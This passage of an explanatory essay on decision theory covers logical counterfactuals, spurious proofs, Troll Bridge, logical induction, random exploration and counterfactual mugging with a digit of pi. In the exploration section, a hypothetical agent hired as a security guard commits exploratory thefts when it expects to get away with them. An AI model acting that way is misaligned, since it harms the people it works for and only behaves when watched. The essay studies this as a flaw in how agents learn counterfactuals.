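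This design solves part of FDT's problem of deciding which other computations change with the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a graph must show that two programs compute the same thing even if one is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. A proof about the whole environment accounts for such equivalences implicitly, wherever the copies are.

The order also changes the effect of a spurious proof. If PA proves that the agent does not take a certain action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome on the list, since everything follows from a contradiction. So the agent takes either that action or another that provably leads to the best outcome. Assuming that PA proves only truths, the agent cannot take the action that PA has ruled out, so it takes the other one and gets the best outcome. If PA has not ruled out any action, the proofs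 that the agent finds are genuine. The agent therefore gets the best outcome it can prove attainable, without a separate chicken rule.

The protection disappears when the agent is not reasoning about itself. Suppose that the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, and so proves that if it did, the outcome would be worth 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count. But Med leads to an outcome worth 2, so the recommendation is wrong whether or not the program counts as an agent.

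Even when an agent applies the procedure to its own actions, it finds only outcomes it can prove. The procedure may fail when the environment involves chance, or when other agents are also searching for proofs about what the agent will do. In a game due to Slepnev, a human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human remembers that the agent is a good predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The agent holds the 9 fixed because it can derive that number from the human's reasoning, although the human wrote 9 only because the agent would respond by writing 1.

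No program can be sure that its hardware works, but Demski and Garrabrant think that making the agent slightly uncertain often fails to remove these difficulties. If the agent is 95% certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious argument can still work within that 95%. Doubt about hardware can also make the agent consider the wrong alternative. Suppose an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged agent to do badly in many other ways, so going right looks terrible to it, whatever is at the end of the right-hand path.

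### Short proofs as a guide to counterfactuals

At a May 2015 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, Scott Garrabrant proposed a different use for the length of proofs. Suppose PA proves both "if A, then B" and "if A, then not-B", but the shortest proof of the first is much shorter than that of the second. He conjectured that, in this case, B really would have been true if A had been true.

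The van example fits the conjecture. Proving that the van comes out of the tunnel twenty minutes after entering it takes only facts about the road, while proving that it comes out at midnight requires first showing that the program does not return "tunnel", which may take a very long calculation if the order number is large. Garrabrant deliberately kept the conjecture informal, without defining "much shorter", choosing a proof system or saying what makes a counterfactual correct. People at the workshop still tried for some time to find a counterexample, but failed.

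Sam Eisenstat then found one. The simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses two programs:

```
World U:
  if A = 1: pay 10 if PA is consistent, and 0 if it is not
  otherwise, pay 5

Agent A:
  if PA proves (A = 1 → U = 10), return 1
  otherwise, return 2
```

PA is consistent, so it seems that returning 1 would pay 10. But PA proves that returning 1 pays nothing:

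1. Suppose that the agent returns 1. Its search must have succeeded, so PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10".
2. PA can check that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent returns 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the world pays 10. The world pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, PA is inconsistent, and the world pays 0.

PA does not prove the opposite conditional, that if the agent returns 1, it receives something other than 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had returned 1, it would have received 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. In fact, the agent returns 2 and receives 5.

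Eisenstat's example also works when both conditionals have proofs, so it counts against the conjecture even if the conjecture was only about such cases. If the agent searches only for proofs up to length n, then returning 1 provably yields 10 in PA, because a proof can trace the agent's computation, show that it returns 2, and derive anything from the supposition that it returns 1. This proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and returned 1. The length of the misleading proof grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, so for large n it is much shorter than the other proof.

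Our intuition might be wrong, since few people have firm views about what would follow if a program returned something else. But Eisenstat's post identifies a specific flaw in the argument. Line 1 uses the agent's action to draw a conclusion about the search that produced it. In a causal model, we would cut the link between the action and its causes before supposing a different action, so we could not draw this conclusion. The inference is logically valid, but it concerns what the action would be evidence for.

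*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by adding premises. To keep the fact that PA is consistent, for example, we add it to the supposition that the agent returns 1 and compare proofs from both premises. There is now a very short proof that the world pays 10, because we can read this off the text of U. The proof that it pays nothing is longer because it still has to use Gödel's theorem. The premises are inconsistent, so everything follows from them, but the proposal gives each consequence a score between 0 and 1. The score is higher the shorter the consequence's proof is relative to the proof of its negation.

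The scores are sensible in some familiar cases. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very long, so a mathematician can work out many consequences of the theorem being false before reaching a contradiction. The proposal does less well with nineteenth-century naive set theory. Its axioms lead quickly to a contradiction, yet mathematicians reasoned with them mostly coherently until Bertrand Russell pointed out the contradiction.

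An update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. Even before that, the proposal no longer relied on proof length alone to identify the right counterfactual, since someone had to decide to hold the consistency of PA fixed. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless later used proof length in a method for assigning numbers to mathematical statements, which gives definite answers about impossible suppositions. The numbers had to be more general than ordinary probabilities.

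### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski presents Eisenstat's problem as a story about a troll. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and the troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the purely logical version, the reason counts as dumb if PA, which the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. A simple version of the agent crosses if it can prove that crossing is worth 10, and otherwise stays.

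Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can prove Q:

1. Suppose that Q is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is worth 10. PA can check this, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
3. PA then proves that the payoff is 10 and, from Q, that it is −10. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff really is −10.
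5. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

The agent does not cross, although PA is consistent and the bridge would have held. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded, since the agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the decision itself in the logical version, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove its own consistency, and an agent that acts only on proofs cannot take a small risk.

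One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Demski agrees that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but compares it with that of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, yet concludes that it would fail because only poor players put their queen in danger and poor players would bungle the next three moves. He argues that to judge a move, we have to work out its consequences before we conclude anything about the sanity of a player who makes it. Another commenter argued that somebody who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should use the conditional to predict an explosion, but that the agent should not use it to decide whether to cross.

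The drawback is clearer in a version with probabilities. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. Its chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing probability 0, and stay if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, but crosses anyway. Crossing did not have the higher expected value, so the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge explodes. The agent can prove all this itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and it stays.

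The sizes of the payoffs barely affect this argument. If the agent lost only a millionth of a unit in an explosion and gained 10 by crossing safely, it would still refuse to cross, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it did. An agent that merely doubted its own logic would weigh a small chance of a tiny loss against a likely gain, and cross. Similar arguments apply to some agents that learn by random exploration, if the troll also punishes random crossings.

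The agent's proof is valid, and its conclusion is true because the conditional is material and the agent does not cross. Troll Bridge shows that an agent can prove that an action leads to disaster even when the action would have been safe. The agent should not treat such a proof as a forecast, but the example gives no reason to distrust the proof itself. Troll Bridge also makes the chicken rule harder to defend, since in the version with probabilities the rule produces the behavior that the troll punishes. Without the rule, though, the agent is again exposed to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common.

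### Reasoning from an action to its causes

Eisenstat's diagnosis suggests that an agent should never reason from a supposed action back to what produced it, but this cannot mean holding fixed everything before the action. In Slepnev and Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, the world runs the agent first to fill the box and then to choose. To take one box, the agent has to let the earlier run change with the later one. In Troll Bridge, the agent's search for proofs also comes before its action, but the agent should not conclude that the search found a proof that only an inconsistent theory contains. PA proves both conditionals, so the agent cannot choose between them by checking whether they are provable.

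FDT's graph gives the desired result in these examples. If we set the agent's output to "cross" and cut the link between that output and the instructions that determine it, PA stays consistent and the bridge holds. If we set the output to "one box", both runs of the program change. But proof search was attractive because it seemed to make such a graph unnecessary.

Williamson's account does not help either, because it holds all necessary truths fixed, including both the consistency of PA and the agent's actual output. A usable constraint has to hold fixed that PA is consistent but not that the program returns its actual output. It also has to let the agent rely on a consistency claim that its own theory cannot prove.

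Demski and Garrabrant explain why the right answer is nevertheless obvious to us. When we describe the five-and-ten problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, so we can replace the agent with a different one and see how much money it gets. The agent inside the problem has only the texts of the two programs, and neither shows where that division lies.

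## Probabilities under a supposition known to be impossible

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot take a risk, even a good one. If Newcomb's predictor errs once in a hundred cases, nobody can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000, because occasionally it pays nothing. The agent instead needs the probability of each result if it returned each option. It will return only one option, so for the others it needs probabilities under a false supposition, and if it knows its own function, that supposition is impossible.

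### Conditioning and imaging

Decision theorists have two main ways of finding a probability under a supposition. *Conditioning* discards the worlds where the supposition is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. *Imaging* instead moves each world's probability to the closest world where the supposition is true, or divides it among the closest such worlds if there are several. Kocurek describes EDT as conditioning on the agent's act, CDT as imaging on the act, and FDT as imaging on the output of the agent's function.

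Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two. The table shows her current probabilities and where each one moves when she images on taking two boxes.

| Her choice and box B | Probability now | Imaging on the act | Imaging on the function's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 49.5% | Two boxes, full | Two boxes, empty |
| One box, empty | 0.5% | Two boxes, empty | Two boxes, full |
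| Two boxes, full | 0.5% | Stays | Stays |
| Two boxes, empty | 49.5% | Stays | Stays |

If she conditions on taking two boxes, she drops the first two rows, and the probability that box B is full is 0.5/50, or 1%. If she images on her act, she leaves the box's contents unchanged, so the probability that it is full is 49.5% + 0.5% = 50%. If she images on her function's output, she also changes the prediction, keeping correct predictions correct and mistaken ones mistaken, so the probability is again 1%.

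Conditioning and FDT's kind of imaging give different probabilities in an example that Kocurek uses, where a brain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and 90% of those with it smoke but 10% of those without it do. Conditioning on smoking raises an agent's probability that she has the lesion from 50% to 90%. Imaging on smoking, or on her function's returning "smoke", leaves it at 50%, because the lesion depends on neither.

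An agent who already knows what she will do cannot condition on doing something else. The probability of B given A is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A. If she is certain that A is false, this is 0/0, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. Imaging doesn't require this division, so an agent who is certain of taking one box can still move the 99% she assigns to "one box, full" to "two boxes, empty".

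However, she needs a world to move the probability to, and f(x) has its actual value in every possible world. FDT therefore needs impossible worlds, or a graph that serves the same purpose. Schwarz adds that we understand fairly well how to suppose a particular event at a particular time, but have no good model for suppositions without such limits, even possible ones. When we suppose that Ann struck her match, we can keep the world as it was until just before the strike. The output of a function has no date, so we can't find the closest world by keeping everything that came earlier.

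### Schwarz's objection and two kinds of "not"

Schwarz doubts that the numbers we get from an impossible supposition are probabilities at all. According to the standard axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov formulated, a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, and the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. Kocurek gives the objection in a short form that supposes an outright contradiction:

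1. Suppose that A and not-A are both true. Under this supposition, "A and not-A" has probability 1.
2. Neither part can be less probable than the conjunction, so A has probability 1, and so does not-A.
3. But if A has probability 1, the axioms give not-A probability 0.

Schwarz's own version works without an explicit contradiction. When the van's program supposes that f(91) = "tunnel", it presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since an agent that doubts whether 0 = 1 cannot calculate anything. But arithmetic and the program's instructions together entail that f(91) = "bridge". The program is then certain of the premises but gives the conclusion probability 0, which no probability function allows. MacAskill also mentions this difficulty in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

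Breaking the probability axioms affects an agent's choices. The vacuist agent in Newcomb's problem had probabilities that added up to 2, and after she rescaled them, her verdict depended on how many states she listed. Schwarz also worries about James Joyce's theorem, which derives the rule of maximising expected value from simpler conditions on preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares claim they can adapt the theorem to FDT, but it assumes that probabilities under a supposition obey the axioms. It also assumes that an agent who supposes that she performs an act is certain, under that supposition, that she performs it. Schwarz thinks FDT violates the second assumption in cases of blackmail. If FDT recommended refusing to pay, a good predictor would probably not have sent the threat, so the agent would have had nothing to refuse.

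Kocurek replies that the derivation confuses the agent's "not" with the "not" of the theorist who describes the agent's beliefs and states the axioms. He writes ¬, ∧ and ∨ for the agent's "not", "and" and "or", and −, ∩ and ∪ for the theorist's. The theorist's symbols always keep their classical meaning, so −A holds at a world exactly when A does not, whatever the agent means by ¬A.

His example is an agent who follows intuitionistic logic and so does not accept that A or ¬A always holds. To give it some numbers, suppose that she counts a conjecture A as true only if it has a proof and ¬A as true only if A has a refutation. She thinks a proof exists with probability 30%, a refutation with probability 20%, and neither with probability 50%. Then:

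- P(A) = 0.3, P(¬A) = 0.2 and P(A ∨ ¬A) = 0.5.
- P(−A) = 0.7 and P(A ∪ −A) = 1.

The first line would violate the axioms if ¬ and ∨ had their classical meanings. But the theorist states the axioms with − and ∪, and the second line satisfies them. The same distinction answers the derivation. An agent who supposes a contradiction gives A ∧ ¬A probability 1, but A ∩ −A still has probability 0, because A never both holds and fails to hold at the same point of evaluation. Similarly, the van's program can give probability 1 to its instructions, to arithmetic and to "tunnel" while giving "bridge" probability 0. Its probabilities are then spread over points where its own rules of inference fail.

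This preserves the axioms, but, as with impossible worlds, the agent can no longer assume that what follows from its certainties is also certain. The states in an expected-value calculation must also be mutually exclusive in the theorist's sense. If the supposition leads to points where "box B is full" and "box B is empty" are both true, these points form a separate state, and someone has to assign that state a value.

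Kocurek's answer also does not determine which probabilities to use. Under the supposition that f(91) = "tunnel", one probability function might assign a 90% chance to the van arriving early and another a 90% chance to it arriving late, and both can satisfy the axioms. Kocurek's method of reinterpreting the agent's words does not determine which function to use, because even a list of the reasonable interpretations would not show how much weight each one should get.

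### Uncertainty about a known program

An agent may be able to avoid the impossible supposition by comparing its options before it has worked out which one it will return. As long as it gives each output some positive probability, it can condition on each one. To do this, it must assign probabilities to statements whose truth or falsity already follows from logic.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose algorithm we know but whose output we do not. We may be uncertain because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because the computer is calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't worked it out ourselves. We have to look at the coin to resolve the first uncertainty, but we can resolve the second, called logical uncertainty, by thinking.

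Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a statement is never more probable than what it implies. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Demski and Garrabrant note that, by the same reasoning, a perfectly coherent agent that knows its own source code already knows its action.

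Searching for proofs does not provide probabilities, because the search either finds a proof within its limit or does not. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes this point about FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. The paper presents logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow deductive process adds some theorems to a list, and traders buy and sell shares. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out in a number of steps at most polynomial in the day number. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded while its possible gains grow without limit, where the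 possible gains and losses are those under truth values that the theorems listed so far leave open. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

The older requirement was that no bookmaker could sell a reasoner a set of bets that was sure to lose money. Only a reasoner who knew all of logic could meet it, because a bookmaker could exploit anyone who didn't know even one logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by limiting how fast the bookmaker can think.

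Suppose the van's program receives an endless series of order numbers, each far too long for the market to test in time. If the prices of "tunnel" and "bridge" for the latest order were 45 cents each, a trader could buy both shares for 90 cents. Exactly one would eventually pay $1, so the trader would make 10 cents without knowing which. If this kept happening, the trader would exploit the market. The two prices must therefore come to total about $1 while the answers are still unknown. Similarly, if no fast method can predict remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. If the price stayed at 6 cents, a trader could keep buying shares, and a tenth of them would pay $1.

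Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. For any one trader, they can find prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and each day sets prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. The algorithm is extremely slow and they do not intend it to be run. Its guarantees concern the long run.

A logical inductor gives an agent some of what FDT's graph was meant to provide. If the predictor's model provably always returns what the agent returns, a trader could profit from prices that treated the two outputs as independent. The prices therefore come to reflect the connection, even if nobody has listed the agent's copies. Suppose the agent prices "f(x) = one box" at 60 cents and "f(x) = one box and box B is full" at 59.4 cents. The conditional probability of a full box is then 59.4/60, or 99%.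 If the corresponding prices for two boxes are 40 cents and 0.4 cents, the probability is 1%. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same values as in FDT.

But because the agent is conditioning, it also treats mere correlations as reasons. If agents with the lesion tend to return "smoke", an agent unsure of its output will count smoking as bad news, as EDT does.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes this evidential route. It describes an agent that treats whole universes, itself included, as programs. The agent is uncertain which universe it is in and which policy it is running, and it conditions its predictions on each action. The paper offers this as a way to capture the main intuitions behind FDT without logical counterfactuals, which it describes as not yet mathematically well defined. An agent that is uncertain which program it is can suppose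 a different action without supposing anything impossible, as on the non-rigid reading of "my decision algorithm". But once it identifies its own program and works out the output, conditioning on any other action again gives 0/0.

Garrabrant and colleagues also want a good reasoner to give sensible answers to counterpossible questions. For example, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false may mention non-modular elliptic curves rather than reply that everything would follow. Garrabrant and colleagues claim that their algorithm meets twelve of the seventeen aims they list, but describe its position on this one as "interesting but unclear".

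### Options with almost no probability

Conditioning becomes unreliable before an output's probability reaches zero. Suppose the agent gives taking two boxes a price of 0.1 cents. An error of only 0.05 cents in the price of "two boxes and box B is full" then makes the conditional probability wrong by 50 percentage points, so a price can be very accurate in absolute terms and still be useless for comparing options.

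We might expect traders to correct the error. Suppose that an agent can go left or right each day, and that it prices "right" at 0.1 cents and "right, and the path is good" at 0.002 cents. Its probability that the path is good, given that it goes right, is then 2%. A trader who thinks the true probability is 99% can buy one share in "right, and the path is good" and pay for it by selling a fiftieth of a share in "right".

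- If the agent goes right and the path is good, the trader gains 98 cents.
- If the agent goes right and the path is bad, the trader loses 2 cents.
- If the agent goes left, both shares are worthless, and the trader neither gains nor loses.

This is an excellent bet, but it pays only if the agent goes right, and the agent goes left because it expects the right path to be bad. The trader may therefore never make money, and the market can satisfy the criterion without correcting a mistake that no trader can profit from. Demski and Garrabrant describe a general danger that a bad estimate of an action can stop the agent from taking it, which removes the feedback that would have corrected the estimate. The low estimate here persists because it is never tested, whereas with spurious proofs the agent made its low estimate true by acting on it.

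### Random exploration

One remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability, epsilon, so that it occasionally tries every action. An agent that usually takes $5 but is made to take the $10 once in a hundred rounds will find out that the $10 note is worth $10. Demski and Garrabrant think that an agent can learn realistic counterfactuals this way if it plays similar games often enough, at least if its hypotheses are good enough to describe its world.

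The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew that it was about to act normally, it could treat the random rounds as a different kind of case and ignore what it learned from them. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This rule resembles the chicken rule for agents that search for proofs, but its purpose here is to keep the probabilities away from 0 and to collect evidence.

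The evidence can still mislead. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants somebody who would not steal even if they could get away with it. An exploratory theft may go well for the agent, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. But a settled policy of stealing would go badly, because the interviewer would notice it and hire somebody else. Exploring therefore teaches the agent only how stealing turns out for a guard who is normally honest.

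Newcomb's problem shows that the error is systematic. Suppose an agent plays many rounds against a predictor who always foresees the agent's normal choice but never its random ones.

| | Taking one box pays | Taking two boxes pays |
|---|---|---|
| While it normally takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (random rounds) |
| While it normally takes two boxes | $0 (random rounds) | $1,000 |

In both periods, the random rounds suggest that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, the same difference that CDT calculates. A random choice does not come from the agent's normal function, so the prediction does not change with it. If the agent compared the two periods, it would notice that it was richer when it normally took one box, but it would be learning this from a change of habit rather than from random exploration.

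Whether this counts as an error depends on whether one accepts CDT or FDT. A defender of CDT can say that exploration has correctly shown what each act causes. But the security guard example is harder to dismiss, because the agent who learns from his random thefts adopts a policy that makes him lose his job. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that counterfactuals aren't guaranteed to be realistic without exploration, and that agents who explore still sometimes get them wrong.

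### A coin made of arithmetic

When agents consider how they would have acted on different information, they also need probabilities for things they have already ruled out. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by stating the probability he believes.

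Suppose Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½ and she always loses 25 cents. So before the deal, she would want to commit to hiding every card. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends that she hide the low card even after she has seen it, because her earlier self would have chosen that policy.

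Demski and Garrabrant describe the game as equivalent to a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $1. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50. Once the coin lands tails, paying just costs the agent $1, but UDT still recommends it.

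In the version with a logical coin, the predictor uses a remote digit of π instead. If the digit is odd, she asks for $1, and if it is even, she pays $10 provided that the agent would have paid had it been odd. The digit is odd, and she asks for the money. If q is the probability that the digit is even, a policy of paying is worth 10q − (1 − q), or 11q − 1 dollars. The answer depends on how much of the calculation the agent has done:

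| What the agent has worked out | Probability that the digit is even | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this digit | 50% | $4.50 |
| Some evidence that it is odd | 20% | $1.20 |
| Strong evidence that it is odd | 5% | −$0.45 |
| The digit itself | 0% | −$1.00 |

The verdict changes when q falls below 1/11, or about 9%. With an ordinary coin, the natural state from which to judge the policy is the one just before the toss. The digit of π was never undecided, so the only earlier states are ones in which the agent had thought less.

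*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* holds that a "stupid" agent, one that can't compute the digit, should agree to pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument that seems to extend this to agents that can. An AI that can't compute the digit has to write a successor that can, and the AI receives whatever the successor wins or loses. The AI only has to decide whether the successor will pay when asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet on the digit. If it assigns probability 1/2 to winning $10 and 1/2 to losing $1, it should accept. An AI that would write a successor that pays, but later computes the digit itself and refuses to pay, is not acting as it would have designed itself to act.

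The argument shows what the AI would want before the calculation. Someone who thinks a choice should depend on everything the agent now knows can accept this and still refuse to pay, just as critics of FDT take the visible thousand dollars in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The successor might have been built to pay, and building it that way might have been a good bet, but it might still have no reason of its own to hand over the dollar now.

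One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that the problem may not be well defined. Suppose the digit is even. The predictor must then work out whether the agent would have paid after verifying that the digit was odd, but an agent that checked properly would have found that it was even. If the agent does not check, the difficulty disappears, because the predictor can tell it that the digit is odd and see what it does. We could also suppose that the check malfunctioned, but then the question concerns an agent with reason to doubt its own reasoning.

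The predictor could instead intervene on the agent's program by replacing the result of the digit calculation with "odd" and running the rest. This gives a definite answer if the program calculates the digit in one place and uses the result once. If the program calculates the digit again by another method and compares the results, the predictor has to decide whether to replace the second result too. As with the van's billing program, the answer depends on which connected calculations change.

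Even with a well-defined predictor, we still have to choose the earlier state. A logical inductor's prices change each day, and its definition doesn't specify which day's prices to use for judging policies. Very early prices may be close to arbitrary, since the guarantees hold only in the long run, and by a late day the prices already reflect the digit's actual value. Demski and Garrabrant list combining UDT with logical uncertainty among the open problems of decision theory. They note that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, whereas a realistic agent must be able to think of new possibilities.

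Going back further does not help in general. Suppose the predictor had asked for the dollar because 7 is odd and had promised $10 if 7 had been even. To treat this as a fair bet, the agent would have to judge it from a state in which it did not know whether 7 was odd. An agent that knew so little arithmetic could hardly work out that a policy of paying was worth $4.50.
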